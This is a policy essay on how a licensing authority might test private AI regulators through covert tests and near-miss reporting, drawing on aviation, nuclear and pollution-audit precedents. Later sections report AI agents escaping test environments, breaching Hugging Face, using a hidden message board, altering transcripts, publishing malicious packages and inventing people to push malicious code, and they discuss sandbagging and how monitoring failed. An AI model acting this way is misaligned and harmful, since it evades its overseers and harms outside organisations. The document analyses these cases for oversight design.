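From fiscal year 2018, the TSA also judged airport security directors on how closely their local test results matched those from headquarters. This rule is sensible because it gives directors a reason to test honestly. A private AI regulator could run most of its own tests while the licensing authority independently repeated some of them. The authority could then treat a large gap between the results as a more serious failing than a low score.

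Some leaks were deliberate. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006) found that, between August 2003 and May 2004, staff of the TSA and its private screening contractor followed undercover testers on foot and on camera and broadcast their descriptions to checkpoints. This stopped after an employee of the contractor refused to provide the descriptions. TSA managers denied ordering the broadcasts, but the contractor's staff provided evidence that a TSA manager had done so.

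The TSA was supposed to supervise the contractor but helped it pass. A licensing authority might be tempted to do the same, because a private regulator that failed a test would also embarrass the authority that licensed it. An independent body, such as a state auditor, would have less reason to leak the tests.

Staff who leak word of a test may not be trying to cheat. In April 2006 a TSA official warned staff about tests at airports and described the testers, according to Nextgov's *Report concludes internal e-mail compromised airport security test* (2009). A manager involved said he had thought outsiders might be testing security without permission, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA’s Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009). Staff who are good at spotting suspicious behaviour will sometimes spot the testers and warn one another. The TSA's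 headquarters inspection office now limits this by testing several checkpoints at the same time and then leaving the airport.

### GAO applies for licences under false names

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has tested the NRC itself. The NRC licenses hospitals, builders and others to use radioactive materials, and lets many states issue these licences in its place. *Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007) describes how GAO used fake companies to apply for one licence from the NRC and another from a state. The NRC issued a genuine licence about four weeks later. The state's examiner wanted to visit the company first, so GAO withdrew that application.

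Here the state was stricter than the NRC's own staff, though a government might expect a regulator to which it delegates work to be less strict. The NRC suspended this kind of licensing until it had decided how to fix the problem, and later told its regional offices and the states to visit unknown applicants.

In 2015 GAO tried again with three invented companies. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) reports that two applications failed because officials asked searching questions during their visits. In the third case, the official accepted the company's assurances and GAO got the licence. An authority that just checked whether regulators now visited applicants would have missed this failure, because in these tests the visits worked only when the official was paying attention.

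Two refusals in three tests imply a detection rate of 67%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 9% to 99%. Three tests are far too few to estimate how often officials wrongly grant a licence, but the one they granted proves that an outsider can get a licence under false pretences. That may be all a government needs to know before it changes the rules.

In a third investigation, GAO tested sellers of radioactive material instead of applying to a regulator for a licence. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes two successful purchases with false licences. According to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*, a third order failed because someone recognised the licence as fraudulent. The test proved that the system had failed, but GAO still had to work out who was responsible. It blamed weak NRC rules for the sellers' mistakes.

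### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The NRC tests the guards at nuclear plants by staging mock attacks. NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives the results of 33 exercises in 2025, which also included a fuel facility:

| Result | Exercises |
|---|---|
| Effective defence | 30 |
| Marginal | 1 |
| Ineffective | 2 |

These tests are not covert, because the owner assigns a separate group of guards to take part. More importantly, they measure the guards' performance, not the NRC's. The results would look better if the NRC staged easier attacks. To test the NRC's vigilance, someone would have to ask a plant to leave a gap in its defences and see whether the NRC's team found it. Similarly, when a private AI regulator attacks its clients' models to look for dangerous behaviour, the attacks test the models but not the regulator's skill.

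The NRC plans to hand more of this work to plant owners. After the 2026–2028 cycle, it intends to observe one exercise that the owner conducts. This could save money and help owners find their own weaknesses, but an owner who designs the attack has a reason to choose one that its guards can defeat.

### The Gujarat auditor experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on whether auditors would report more honestly if plants no longer chose and paid them. The sample contained 473 plants, according to 3ie, an organisation that promotes evidence in development policy. A control group kept the usual system, while the researchers changed several things for the other 233 plants:

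- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent agencies repeated some of the measurements, chosen at random.
- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. Under the new system, they made far fewer false reports of compliance, and the plants polluted less. This is unusually good evidence about private oversight because the experiment measured the real harm as well as the quality of the reports. Few of the other measures in nuclear power, aviation or auditing have been checked against real harm in this way.

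The researchers introduced the changes together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. That matters for AI because random assignment would end the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark rely on to keep regulators efficient. A government could keep that competition and still get more honest reports if the repeat measurements caused most of the improvement, but it would have to choose between competition and more honest reports if the central payments did.

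The repeat measurements in Gujarat checked real pollution, not planted violations, so they are not strictly covert tests. Suppose the limit is 150 units, an auditor reports 145 and a second inspector finds 210 a week later. The auditor may have lied, or the plant may have run more cleanly on the day of the audit. Over hundreds of visits, day-to-day changes in how plants run should average out, so a persistent gap in one direction is good evidence of false reporting.

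The government could instead plant a violation by sending the auditor's laboratory a sample with a known amount of pollution. This would show whether the laboratory measures accurately. But an auditor who falsifies results to please clients has no reason to falsify an anonymous sample, and might easily pass the test. Repeating real inspections is better for detecting this kind of dishonesty, though planted violations are more useful for finding faults that both the auditor and the second inspector would overlook.

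### How many tests does a licence decision need?

The council's fire inspection firm found 18 of 20 planted faults, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99% for its detection rate. The lower limit is the rate at which the firm would have a 2.5% chance of finding 18 or more faults, and the upper limit is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of finding 18 or fewer. The firm may therefore miss very few faults, or almost a third of them.

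For a licence, the authority mainly needs to separate good regulators from bad ones. Suppose it runs 25 tests and renews the licence if the regulator finds at least 21 of the faults:

| True detection rate | Chance of renewal |
|---|---|
| 95% | 99% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 80% | 42% |
| 70% | 9% |

Over a three-year licence, this would take only eight or nine tests a year for each regulator, whereas waiting for enough catastrophes would take thousands of years. The method still can't rank good regulators precisely. As with audit firms' deficiency rates, telling a regulator that finds 95% of faults from one that finds 90% would take about 430 tests of each. To show with 95% confidence that it finds at least 99% of faults, a regulator would have to go 299 tests without a miss.

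These calculations assume that the tests are independent. If 25 tests involve only five inspectors, five tests each, a careless inspector may miss several faults for the same reason. With a correlation of 0.5 between one inspector's results, the 25 tests provide about as much information as eight independent ones:

25 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 8.3

An overseer could also get a perfect score by calling everything dangerous. The authority therefore has to include cases without a planted fault and count false alarms. Suppose 5% of AI models have a serious flaw, and an overseer flags 90% of the flawed models and 30% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 45 flawed ones and 285 sound ones. Because 86% of its warnings would be wrong, developers would soon stop taking them seriously.

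### The choice of faults determines what the score means

Suppose a regulator finds 95% of missing documents but only 40% of models that help users make weapons. Its overall score is 84% if 80% of the planted faults are missing documents and the rest are dangerous models, but 51% if those proportions are reversed. Because the overall score depends on the mix of planted faults, the authority should report the score for each type separately and require a minimum score on the dangerous models.

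The TSA's 2016 risk assessment listed 20 ways an attack might pass through the lanes for pre-approved travellers. But GAO found that only one of the 30 test scenarios the agency's operations office selected for fiscal year 2017 covered those lanes. The office relied mainly on its own judgement about which procedures screeners often got wrong, and it wanted to include the full range of procedures. Choosing tests this way is reasonable for training, but the results can give a misleading picture of how well the TSA would stop a likely attack.

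Even a careful risk assessment includes only dangers that somebody has thought of. At Davis-Besse, inspectors might have noticed a planted leak above the legal limit and still not been alarmed by rust on the reactor head. Tests based on incidents abroad or suggestions from outside experts can cover some of the dangers an assessment misses, but not all of them.

### AI models with hidden flaws

AI researchers have developed a similar test, called an auditing game, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and other groups try to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an early game at Anthropic. Researchers trained a language model to exploit errors in the system that scores answers during training, even when this produced answers users didn't want. Three of the four teams discovered this hidden objective. The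 team that failed could question the model but not examine its internal workings or training data.

Three successes in four give a confidence interval from 19% to 99%, so the game is weak evidence of how often auditors would succeed in general. It suggests that access matters. A private regulator that could only send questions to a client's model might fail a test that it would pass with more access, however careful its staff were.

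*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether investigators could detect models that deliberately do badly on tests to hide what they can do. Some of the models were sound, and the investigators could not reliably tell them from the flawed ones. Including sound models makes the exercise closer to a regulator's job than a game in which the players know that the model has a flaw.

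*AuditBench* (2026), a later and larger test, has an automated investigator examine 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The investigator's success varied greatly with how researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. Two regulators could therefore get different scores on the same flaw because one received a version that was easier to detect. To compare them fairly, the authority would have to give them models with flaws that are similarly hard to detect, or give both the same models before either could warn the other.

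Automation could make hundreds of tests practical, but they would measure the regulator's software better than they would measure its staff. Several of the 56 models share a behaviour, so they are not independent examples of 56 different dangers.

All these games test skill. The players know they are looking for hidden flaws and have no client to please, so the games can't show whether they would look as hard on an ordinary working day or report what they found to the government. Lack of skill was not the Gujarat auditors' main problem. To measure attention and honesty, the authority would have to plant faults during a regulator's normal work.

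### Could an authority test AI regulators covertly?

GAO could invent a small company, but inventing a frontier AI developer would be much harder because there are few of them and their regulators would know them well. The authority would probably need a real developer to submit a flawed model as if it were genuine. A developer that liked its lenient regulator would have a reason to reveal the test, and the regulator might also notice that the model differed from the developer's other models.

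The developer would also need legal protection, because giving a regulator a deliberately flawed model or false records might otherwise count as deception. If the law made such tests compulsory, the authority would not depend on volunteers, but the law would need to strictly limit what the authority could ask a developer to do.

Safety also limits what testers can plant. GAO abandoned a test of border controls on radioactive materials because of safety and security concerns, according to its 2022 report. A model that could help someone make a weapon would be dangerous if it leaked or the developer released it by mistake. Testers could use a harmless substitute, as airport testers use mock explosives. For example, they could train a model to reveal a meaningless code under conditions in which a dangerous model would reveal secret instructions. But the regulator might be much better or worse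 at finding the substitute than at finding a dangerous model.

Planting false evidence in a developer's records is safer than planting a flaw in its model. The authority could add an invented report that a model had bypassed a safeguard, then check whether the regulator asked about it. This would test whether the regulator reads the records and follows up on warnings, which the NRC failed to do at Davis-Besse. It would not show whether the regulator can find an unreported flaw in a model.

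Regulators will also learn from the tests. If the authority reuses a flaw, regulators may train their software to recognise it without getting better at finding others. The TSA's inspection office excludes results from officers who have already been tested with the same item. For the same reason, an AI authority would need a steady supply of new flaws, and might have to stop using each one as soon as it told a regulator the result.

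Secrecy can also prevent anyone from fixing the weaknesses that tests find. In March 2026, CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that the Department of Homeland Security had restricted a key finding from new airport tests to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders. The inspector general was still waiting for a formal response nearly five months after completing the report. The TSA had created a process for fixing weaknesses found in tests, but by September 2018 it had not formally resolved any of the nine its inspectors had submitted. An AI authority could publish detection rates without describing the planted flaws, give the regulator the details privately and set a deadline for a new test with different flaws of the same kind.

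## Does judging regulators on near-miss reports stop the reporting?

A licensing authority can plant a fault in secret, but it usually learns of a real near miss only if someone reports it. For AI, the reports would mostly come from developers and their private regulators. If these reports count against them, they have a reason not to report, and the authority loses information that could prevent the next accident.

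### Three ways to lower a count

The number of reported events depends on three things:

reported events = true events × chance of detection × chance of reporting

The chance of detection is the share of events that a developer notices. The chance of reporting is the share of those that it then reports. Suppose two private regulators oversee similar developers. Regulator A makes its clients monitor their models closely and report anything doubtful, while Regulator B is lax about both:

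| | True events per year | Chance of detection | Chance of reporting | Reported events per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator A | 50 | 80% | 90% | 36 |
| Regulator B | 100 | 40% | 50% | 20 |

Regulator A's clients have half as many events as B's but file 80% more reports. An authority that allowed each regulator 30 reports a year would penalise A, the better one. If B made its clients monitor their models as closely as A's do, its count would double to 40, although nothing had become more dangerous.

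Regulator A could halve its count by preventing half the events, which might take years of safety work. It could get the same count by letting its clients halve their monitoring, which saves money, or by telling them to report only the clearest cases, which takes almost no effort. Weighting events by how close they came to catastrophe doesn't solve this, because unreported events still get no weight and hiding the most serious ones improves the score the most.

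Low report counts have misled people before. Workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant brought unusually few concerns to the NRC in the years when acid was eating through the reactor head. The best evidence that incentives change what people report is the Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors. But those auditors had to submit a reading, so a dishonest auditor had to make up a number. A developer can hide a near miss by saying nothing, which is easier to do and harder to prove.

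### Pilots report to NASA instead of the FAA

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a voluntary programme for reporting hazards and mistakes in April 1975. It decided that people would report more if another agency received the reports, and that August it handed the job to NASA, the US space agency. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the procedure. Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude:

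1. The pilot sends NASA a report within ten days. A strip on the form carries the pilot's name and contact details.
2. NASA can use the strip to ask the pilot for more information. It then stamps the strip with the date, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy.
3. NASA deletes everything else that might identify the people involved. It passes urgent hazards to the FAA and publishes its findings.
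4. If the FAA hears about the mistake from someone else, such as an air traffic controller, it can still investigate and find a violation. But the pilot can produce the receipt and avoid a fine or suspension.

The FAA may not use the report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone. Accidents and crimes are exceptions, and NASA forwards those reports with the names included. A pilot also gets no leniency if the violation was deliberate or revealed incompetence, or if the FAA has found another violation in the previous five years. According to the FAA, NASA has never breached confidentiality. NASA employs active and retired pilots, along with retired controllers and mechanics, to run the system, but bars its analysts and managers from also working for the FAA or an airline.

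This design rewards a pilot for reporting a particular mistake, not for having few to report. It also makes the reports nearly useless for ranking airlines, because NASA removes the names and pilots decide whether to file. The number of reports could even rise if the FAA became stricter, because more pilots would want a receipt.

### Just culture in European aviation

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires pilots, engineers, controllers and other aviation staff to report, within 72 hours, any event that may pose a significant risk. Their employer must inform the authority within 72 hours of learning of the event.

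In return, the regulation protects people who report under a principle called just culture. Employers may not punish staff for mistakes that are in keeping with their training and experience. Governments may not start proceedings over unintentional violations they learn of only from a report, although national criminal law can override this. The protection does not cover anyone who deliberately breaks the rules or severely disregards an obvious risk.

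The preamble adds that governments should not use the information they exchange "to establish benchmarks for safety performance". A licensing authority that ranked private regulators by their clients' reports would be setting such benchmarks. The binding text is less specific and forbids using reports to assign blame or liability, or for any purpose except maintaining or improving aviation safety. An authority could argue that removing a bad regulator improves safety, but that would do little to reassure people who feared losing their licence.

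The regulation does let authorities judge how airlines respond to a report. If an airline's analysis reveals a risk, the airline must send the authority its preliminary results and planned action within 30 days of the report. The final results are normally due within three months. The authority then checks whether the action worked and can demand further action.

### What must AI developers report?

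The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Illinois allows 72 hours for ordinary cases.

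California's definition covers four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- harm results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in one incident
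- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Only the deception category can include a near miss. If thieves copied the weights of a dangerous model but had not yet hurt anyone, the developer would not have to report the theft. The reports required by the law are therefore mostly lagging indicators. Even an attack like the one that OpenAI's agents carried out on the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026 might not be reportable unless the agents had also deceived OpenAI in this way.

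The state will also learn little about private regulators from the reports. Each report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, but it doesn't have to name any outside organisation that had assessed the model. The emergency office will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027, so outsiders won't be able to match incidents to assessors either.

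The reports are exempt from public records requests, and even the copies sent to legislators and the governor may have trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). But unlike the FAA, California has not promised to keep reports out of enforcement, and the statute lets the Attorney General pass them to other state agencies and the federal government. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the consequences of the reports as unclear. A cautious developer will assume that they could end up in court.

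According to LawAI, companies that evaluate models also have no legal protection from retaliation if they report a problem. A private AI regulator would lack that protection too.

### OpenAI's disclosures and the California lawsuit

OpenAI began a voluntary reporting scheme on September 16, 2026. Any employee can flag cases where a model acted against its instructions or safety limits, and the company's safety teams decide which to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports a target of six business days for simple cases and 12 for those needing minor investigation, with no deadline for complex ones.

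OpenAI published six reports with the announcement, but warned that they did not show how often such behaviour occurs, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The warning is correct, because the number of published cases depends on which ones the company chooses to publish. OpenAI had earlier decided not to disclose that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki, on the grounds that this was not a security incident. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months after they happened.

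Two months later, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the suit draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including incidents it had started to disclose voluntarily. This could discourage rivals from publishing their own near misses.

But saying little did not protect OpenAI from a lawsuit either. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI told NPR, in a report carried by KPBS, that it had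 engaged constructively with the state and that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem found at every major AI lab.

Aviation's rules would probably not have blocked the central part of the case. As the victim, Hugging Face knew about the attack, so the state could learn of it without a report from OpenAI. A rule like the FAA's might have protected OpenAI's disclosures of incidents that harmed nobody and no outsider had noticed. Those are the near misses a licensing authority is least likely to hear about otherwise.

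### Making it cheaper to report than to hide

Suppose reporting an event costs a developer F in fines, legal risk and lost business. If the developer hides the event, there is a chance q that someone else discovers it, and the developer then pays F plus an extra penalty C for hiding it. The average cost of hiding the event is q(F + C), so reporting is cheaper when:

C > F × (1 − q) / q

If outsiders discover one hidden event in ten, the extra penalty for hiding an event must be more than nine times the cost of reporting it to make reporting worthwhile. SB 53 caps the penalty for failing to report at $1 million and applies it only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. At that discovery rate, even the maximum penalty would make reporting worthwhile only for events that cost less than about $111,000 to report. A company of that size could easily spend more on lawyers after one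 serious incident.

The authority can improve these odds without enormous fines. Leniency for honest reports lowers F. Protecting whistleblowers raises q, and so does letting members of the public report incidents, as California already does.

A penalty for hiding known events also gives developers a reason not to look for them. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, whereas a pilot's ten days can start when the pilot "should have been aware" of the violation. The FAA's wording is better because it doesn't excuse ignorance caused by careless monitoring. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it lost control of its agents in July and learned this only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to require developers to monitor for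 serious incidents while training and evaluating models. That would directly raise the chance of detection.

Rewarding regulators for the number of reports would replace one bad target with another. Regulator B could report hundreds of trivial events and look more diligent than A. The FAA avoids this by tying the reward to a specific violation, so a pilot gains nothing from reporting a hundred harmless events.

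### What could the authority score instead?

The authority could score each regulator on the share of reported problems that its clients fix on time. Suppose A's clients fix 33 of their 36 problems and B's fix 12 of their 20. A scores 92% and B scores 60%, so A no longer suffers for reporting more. The authority would need to retest some of the repairs, because a client can easily close a file without solving the problem. B could still raise its score by reporting only what is easy to fix.

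To discourage that, the authority could also measure how much each regulator's clients leave out. Suppose victims, researchers and whistleblowers discover 20 events at B's clients, and the clients had already reported four of them. This suggests that B's clients report about 20% of their events, so their 20 reports would stand for about 100 events:

20 / 0.20 = 100

The estimated total is very uncertain. Using the 95% confidence interval for the reporting share, it could be from about 46 to 350. The estimate is also probably too low, because developers are more likely to report events they expect outsiders to discover anyway. But the reporting share is useful by itself, because a regulator can raise it only by getting its clients to detect and report more, or by learning what outsiders are about to reveal and reporting that first.

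For licensing decisions, the authority should rely mainly on evidence that a regulator cannot suppress, such as planted faults, repeated inspections and events that are hard to hide. A nuclear plant could hardly keep an emergency shutdown secret from the NRC inspectors who work there. Fewer AI events are this hard to hide. An attack on another company leaves traces on the victim's computers, but a model that conceals a mistake during training may leave traces only in the developer's records.

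A separate body could collect confidential reports of the remaining near misses and tell the authority about the hazards without naming the developer or its regulator. This would preserve the information, but a regulator whose clients kept making the same mistake would go unnoticed unless the inspections caught the problem. The body would also need experts with no current ties to developers or regulators, and AI has far fewer retired specialists to recruit than aviation.

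### Should companies get the same protection as pilots?

Critics can object that confidential reporting shields companies from the consequences of endangering people. The public can't protect itself from incidents it never hears about, and voters can't judge whether the licensing authority responded properly. A developer might also report everything, hoping to make the evidence unusable.

Aviation has a good answer to the last point, because the FAA's ban covers the report and whatever investigators derive from it, but not the same facts from another source. Defenders of confidentiality can add that without it there would often be no report, so the public would learn nothing and the hazard would remain. The lessons from confidential reports can still be made public. NASA publishes its findings, and European governments must publish an annual safety review with anonymised data.

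This defence is convincing for individuals but weaker for companies. A pilot gains nothing by climbing to the wrong altitude, whereas a company that tests a dangerous model without enough monitoring saves money, and often does so deliberately. Anonymity also works poorly with only a few frontier developers, because a description of the model or the incident may be enough to identify the company.

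An AI law could protect employees who report honest mistakes, as European aviation does, and give companies narrower protection. A company would get leniency for a near miss that harmed no outsider, provided it reported promptly and fixed the problem. If an event did harm outsiders, the company would get no leniency and would have to tell the victims. The authority could publish the near misses after a fixed delay, with the companies' names, so that voters could check how the authority had responded. The delay would have to be long enough for the company to fix the problem, but the prospect of publication would still discourage some reports.

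## How well would AI precursors predict severe outcomes?

Even if developers reported every near miss honestly, a licensing authority would still need to know which ones predict something worse. AI has no equivalent of the records that nuclear engineers use to look up how often each pump and valve fails. The available evidence is a run of serious incidents from 2026 and a first attempt to test whether warning signs predict failures. It gives some support for using precursors to forecast more incidents of the same kind, but almost none for using them to forecast a catastrophe.

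### What could an authority count?

Most of the serious incidents in 2026 involved AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser. An authority might collect five measures for each private regulator's clients:

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | Actions outside the agent's approved limits, including blocked ones | Agent-hours |
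| Safeguard failures | Tests in which a forbidden action got past the safeguard | All tests of that safeguard |
| Missed detections | Violations that monitoring did not flag | All violations found by any means, including planted ones |
| Late safeguards | Capability thresholds that a model crossed before the matching safeguard was ready | All capability thresholds crossed |
| Overdue fixes | Known faults past their repair deadline | All known faults due for repair |

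A capability threshold is a level of skill, for example at hacking, above which a model needs stronger safeguards. A developer's models may cross only a few thresholds in a year, so the authority would have to review each case of late safeguards individually rather than calculate a rate.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sorts such measures into two kinds. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator measures how well a safeguard works. Developers would set paired thresholds, so that once the hacking score passes a certain level, the safeguards must stop at least a certain share of attacks. That share depends on how much risk society accepts.

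Suppose society accepts one successful breakout a year from a developer's test environments. If the developer's agents try to break out 200 times a year, containment has to stop 99.5% of the attempts. If the next model tries 2,000 times a year, containment has to stop 99.95%, because a system that still stopped only 99.5% would let ten breakouts through.

Developers don't always make these pairs explicit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 6% for its control indicators, partly because its framework did not set out which level of containment each capability threshold required.

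The number of successful breakouts hides an important difference between developers. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, splits the rate into two parts:

rate of successful breakouts = rate of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose Developer A's agents make ten breakout attempts per 1,000 hours and 1% succeed, while Developer B's make 0.2 attempts and 50% succeed. Both have 0.1 breakouts per 1,000 hours. But if a faulty software update removed the barriers at both companies, A would have 50 times as many breakouts as B.

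To tell A from B, the authority needs to know about blocked attempts, but hardly anyone publishes them. Bouke examined 102 evaluations of agents and found that only 11 scored blocked attempts separately from successful ones. In one study that did separate them, agents attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three. Bouke also examined 22 incident reports, which do not give the number of attempts blocked by the barriers before one got through, so nobody can use them to calculate how likely an attempt was to succeed.

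Precursor rates depend on the unit in the denominator, such as a step or a run. If an agent has a 1% chance of breaking out at each step and doesn't stop or finish early, it has about a 10% chance of breaking out within ten steps and a 63% chance within 100. A rate per run is therefore hard to interpret without the length of the run. Bouke found 17 different units in the evaluations, from a single use of a tool to a minute of running time.

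Task difficulty also affects the rate. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking evaluation where the breach began. These were 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a developer could cut the number of discussed tasks by about 70%, without changing its agents, by reducing the share of unsolvable tasks from 22% to 5%.

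A count of incidents can also stay level while the danger grows. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack. The rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as passing on data the other agent should not have had, became much more common.

### The Hugging Face breach

There were several warning signs before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On May 8 an agent that could not finish its task without internet access tried to break into a shared server that supplied software packages. It failed, but other agents started leaving one another messages on the server, and by May 26 some had used the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around that time.

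On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to the hacking evaluation but advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. The server failed on July 4, and OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The company fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the evaluations on July 7, when a measure of overdue fixes might well have looked good. On July 8 agents got out through a different weakness, and from July 11 to 13 they broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

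According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on warning signs before the breach. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions to the agents' tasks, whereas METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. An authority that classified incidents by motive would have to decide which account to believe.

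METR also found that agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only in small ways. According to OpenAI, none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors use. An authority should still calculate missed detections from records that agents cannot edit, because otherwise the most deceptive agents might have the fewest recorded misses.

### Two more incidents in July

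The breach led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. In six of them, models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the connection open. In one case the model Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems.

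The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately opened the internet connection to see what the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it.

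The three cases had different barriers left at the end:

| Incident | Barriers that failed or were off | Barriers that held | Who detected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Isolation from the internet, separation between agents, response to earlier alerts | Some access controls at Hugging Face; changes to its source code never reached released software | Hugging Face found the intrusion; OpenAI traced it to its agents |
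| Anthropic | Isolation from the internet, real-time monitoring, weak security at the targets | The package registry removed the malicious package after about an hour; one model stopped by itself | Anthropic, in a review of old runs |
| AISI | Misuse filters (switched off), limits on internet use, real-time monitoring | The maintainer refused the code; a member of the public opened a suspicious file in isolation | AISI's general security monitoring |

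OpenAI credits its own monitoring more than California's complaint does. It says an alert on July 19 started its investigation, and an exchange with Hugging Face the next day pointed to the same incident. But Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on July 16, three days before the alert.

AISI's agents had been active for up to three days before anyone noticed. Anthropic's earliest incident went undetected from April to July, and the first two victims the company contacted had not noticed anything either. Public databases will therefore miss some incidents of this kind.

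The table omits AISI's separation of the agents from its own internal systems because no agent tried to break through it, so its strength was not tested.

Unsanctioned behaviour occurred in 8.2% of AISI's runs, while Anthropic found break-ins in 0.004% of the runs it reviewed. These rates are hard to compare as measures of carelessness because AISI counted any action beyond the limits of the test, whereas Anthropic counted only break-ins. AISI had also deliberately given its agents internet access. A licensing authority that let each regulator choose its own definitions would get figures just as hard to compare.

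Comparing models within AISI's exercise is fairer. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. If the runs were independent, chance would produce such a gap about 2% of the time. But the runs were not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

### A severity weight for one incident

The NRC scores a nuclear event by the chance that it would have ended in core damage. An analyst could try the same with the malicious code in AISI's exercise. Let the catastrophe be an attack that shuts down hospitals or power supplies across a country. All the probabilities here are invented:

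- a 5% chance that the maintainer approves the code
- a 20% chance that approved code spreads widely before anyone notices
- a 2% chance that widespread malicious code causes the catastrophe

The maintainer did refuse the code, but nuclear analysts give a barrier that held its ordinary chance of failing, so the 5% stays:

| Maintainer approves | Code spreads | Essential services fail | Result | Probability |
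|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | No harm | 0.95 |
| Yes | No | – | Limited harm | 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04 |
| Yes | Yes | No | Serious harm | 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.98 = 0.0098 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Catastrophe | 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.0002 |

The event scores 200 in a million. For comparison, suppose the registry had a 2% chance of leaving Mythos 5's package online long enough for it to spread widely, and the agents inside Hugging Face had a 5% chance of tampering with widely used software before anyone stopped them. With the same 2% chance for the last step, the package incident scores 400 in a million and the Hugging Face incident scores 1,000 in a million.

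Each score depends on a guess about one barrier, whether that is the maintainer, the registry or Hugging Face's defenders. The next table makes that barrier ten times less likely to fail, then ten times more likely:

| Incident | Ten times less likely | First guess | Ten times more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Malicious package | 40 | 400 | 4,000 |
| Code for the open-source project | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |

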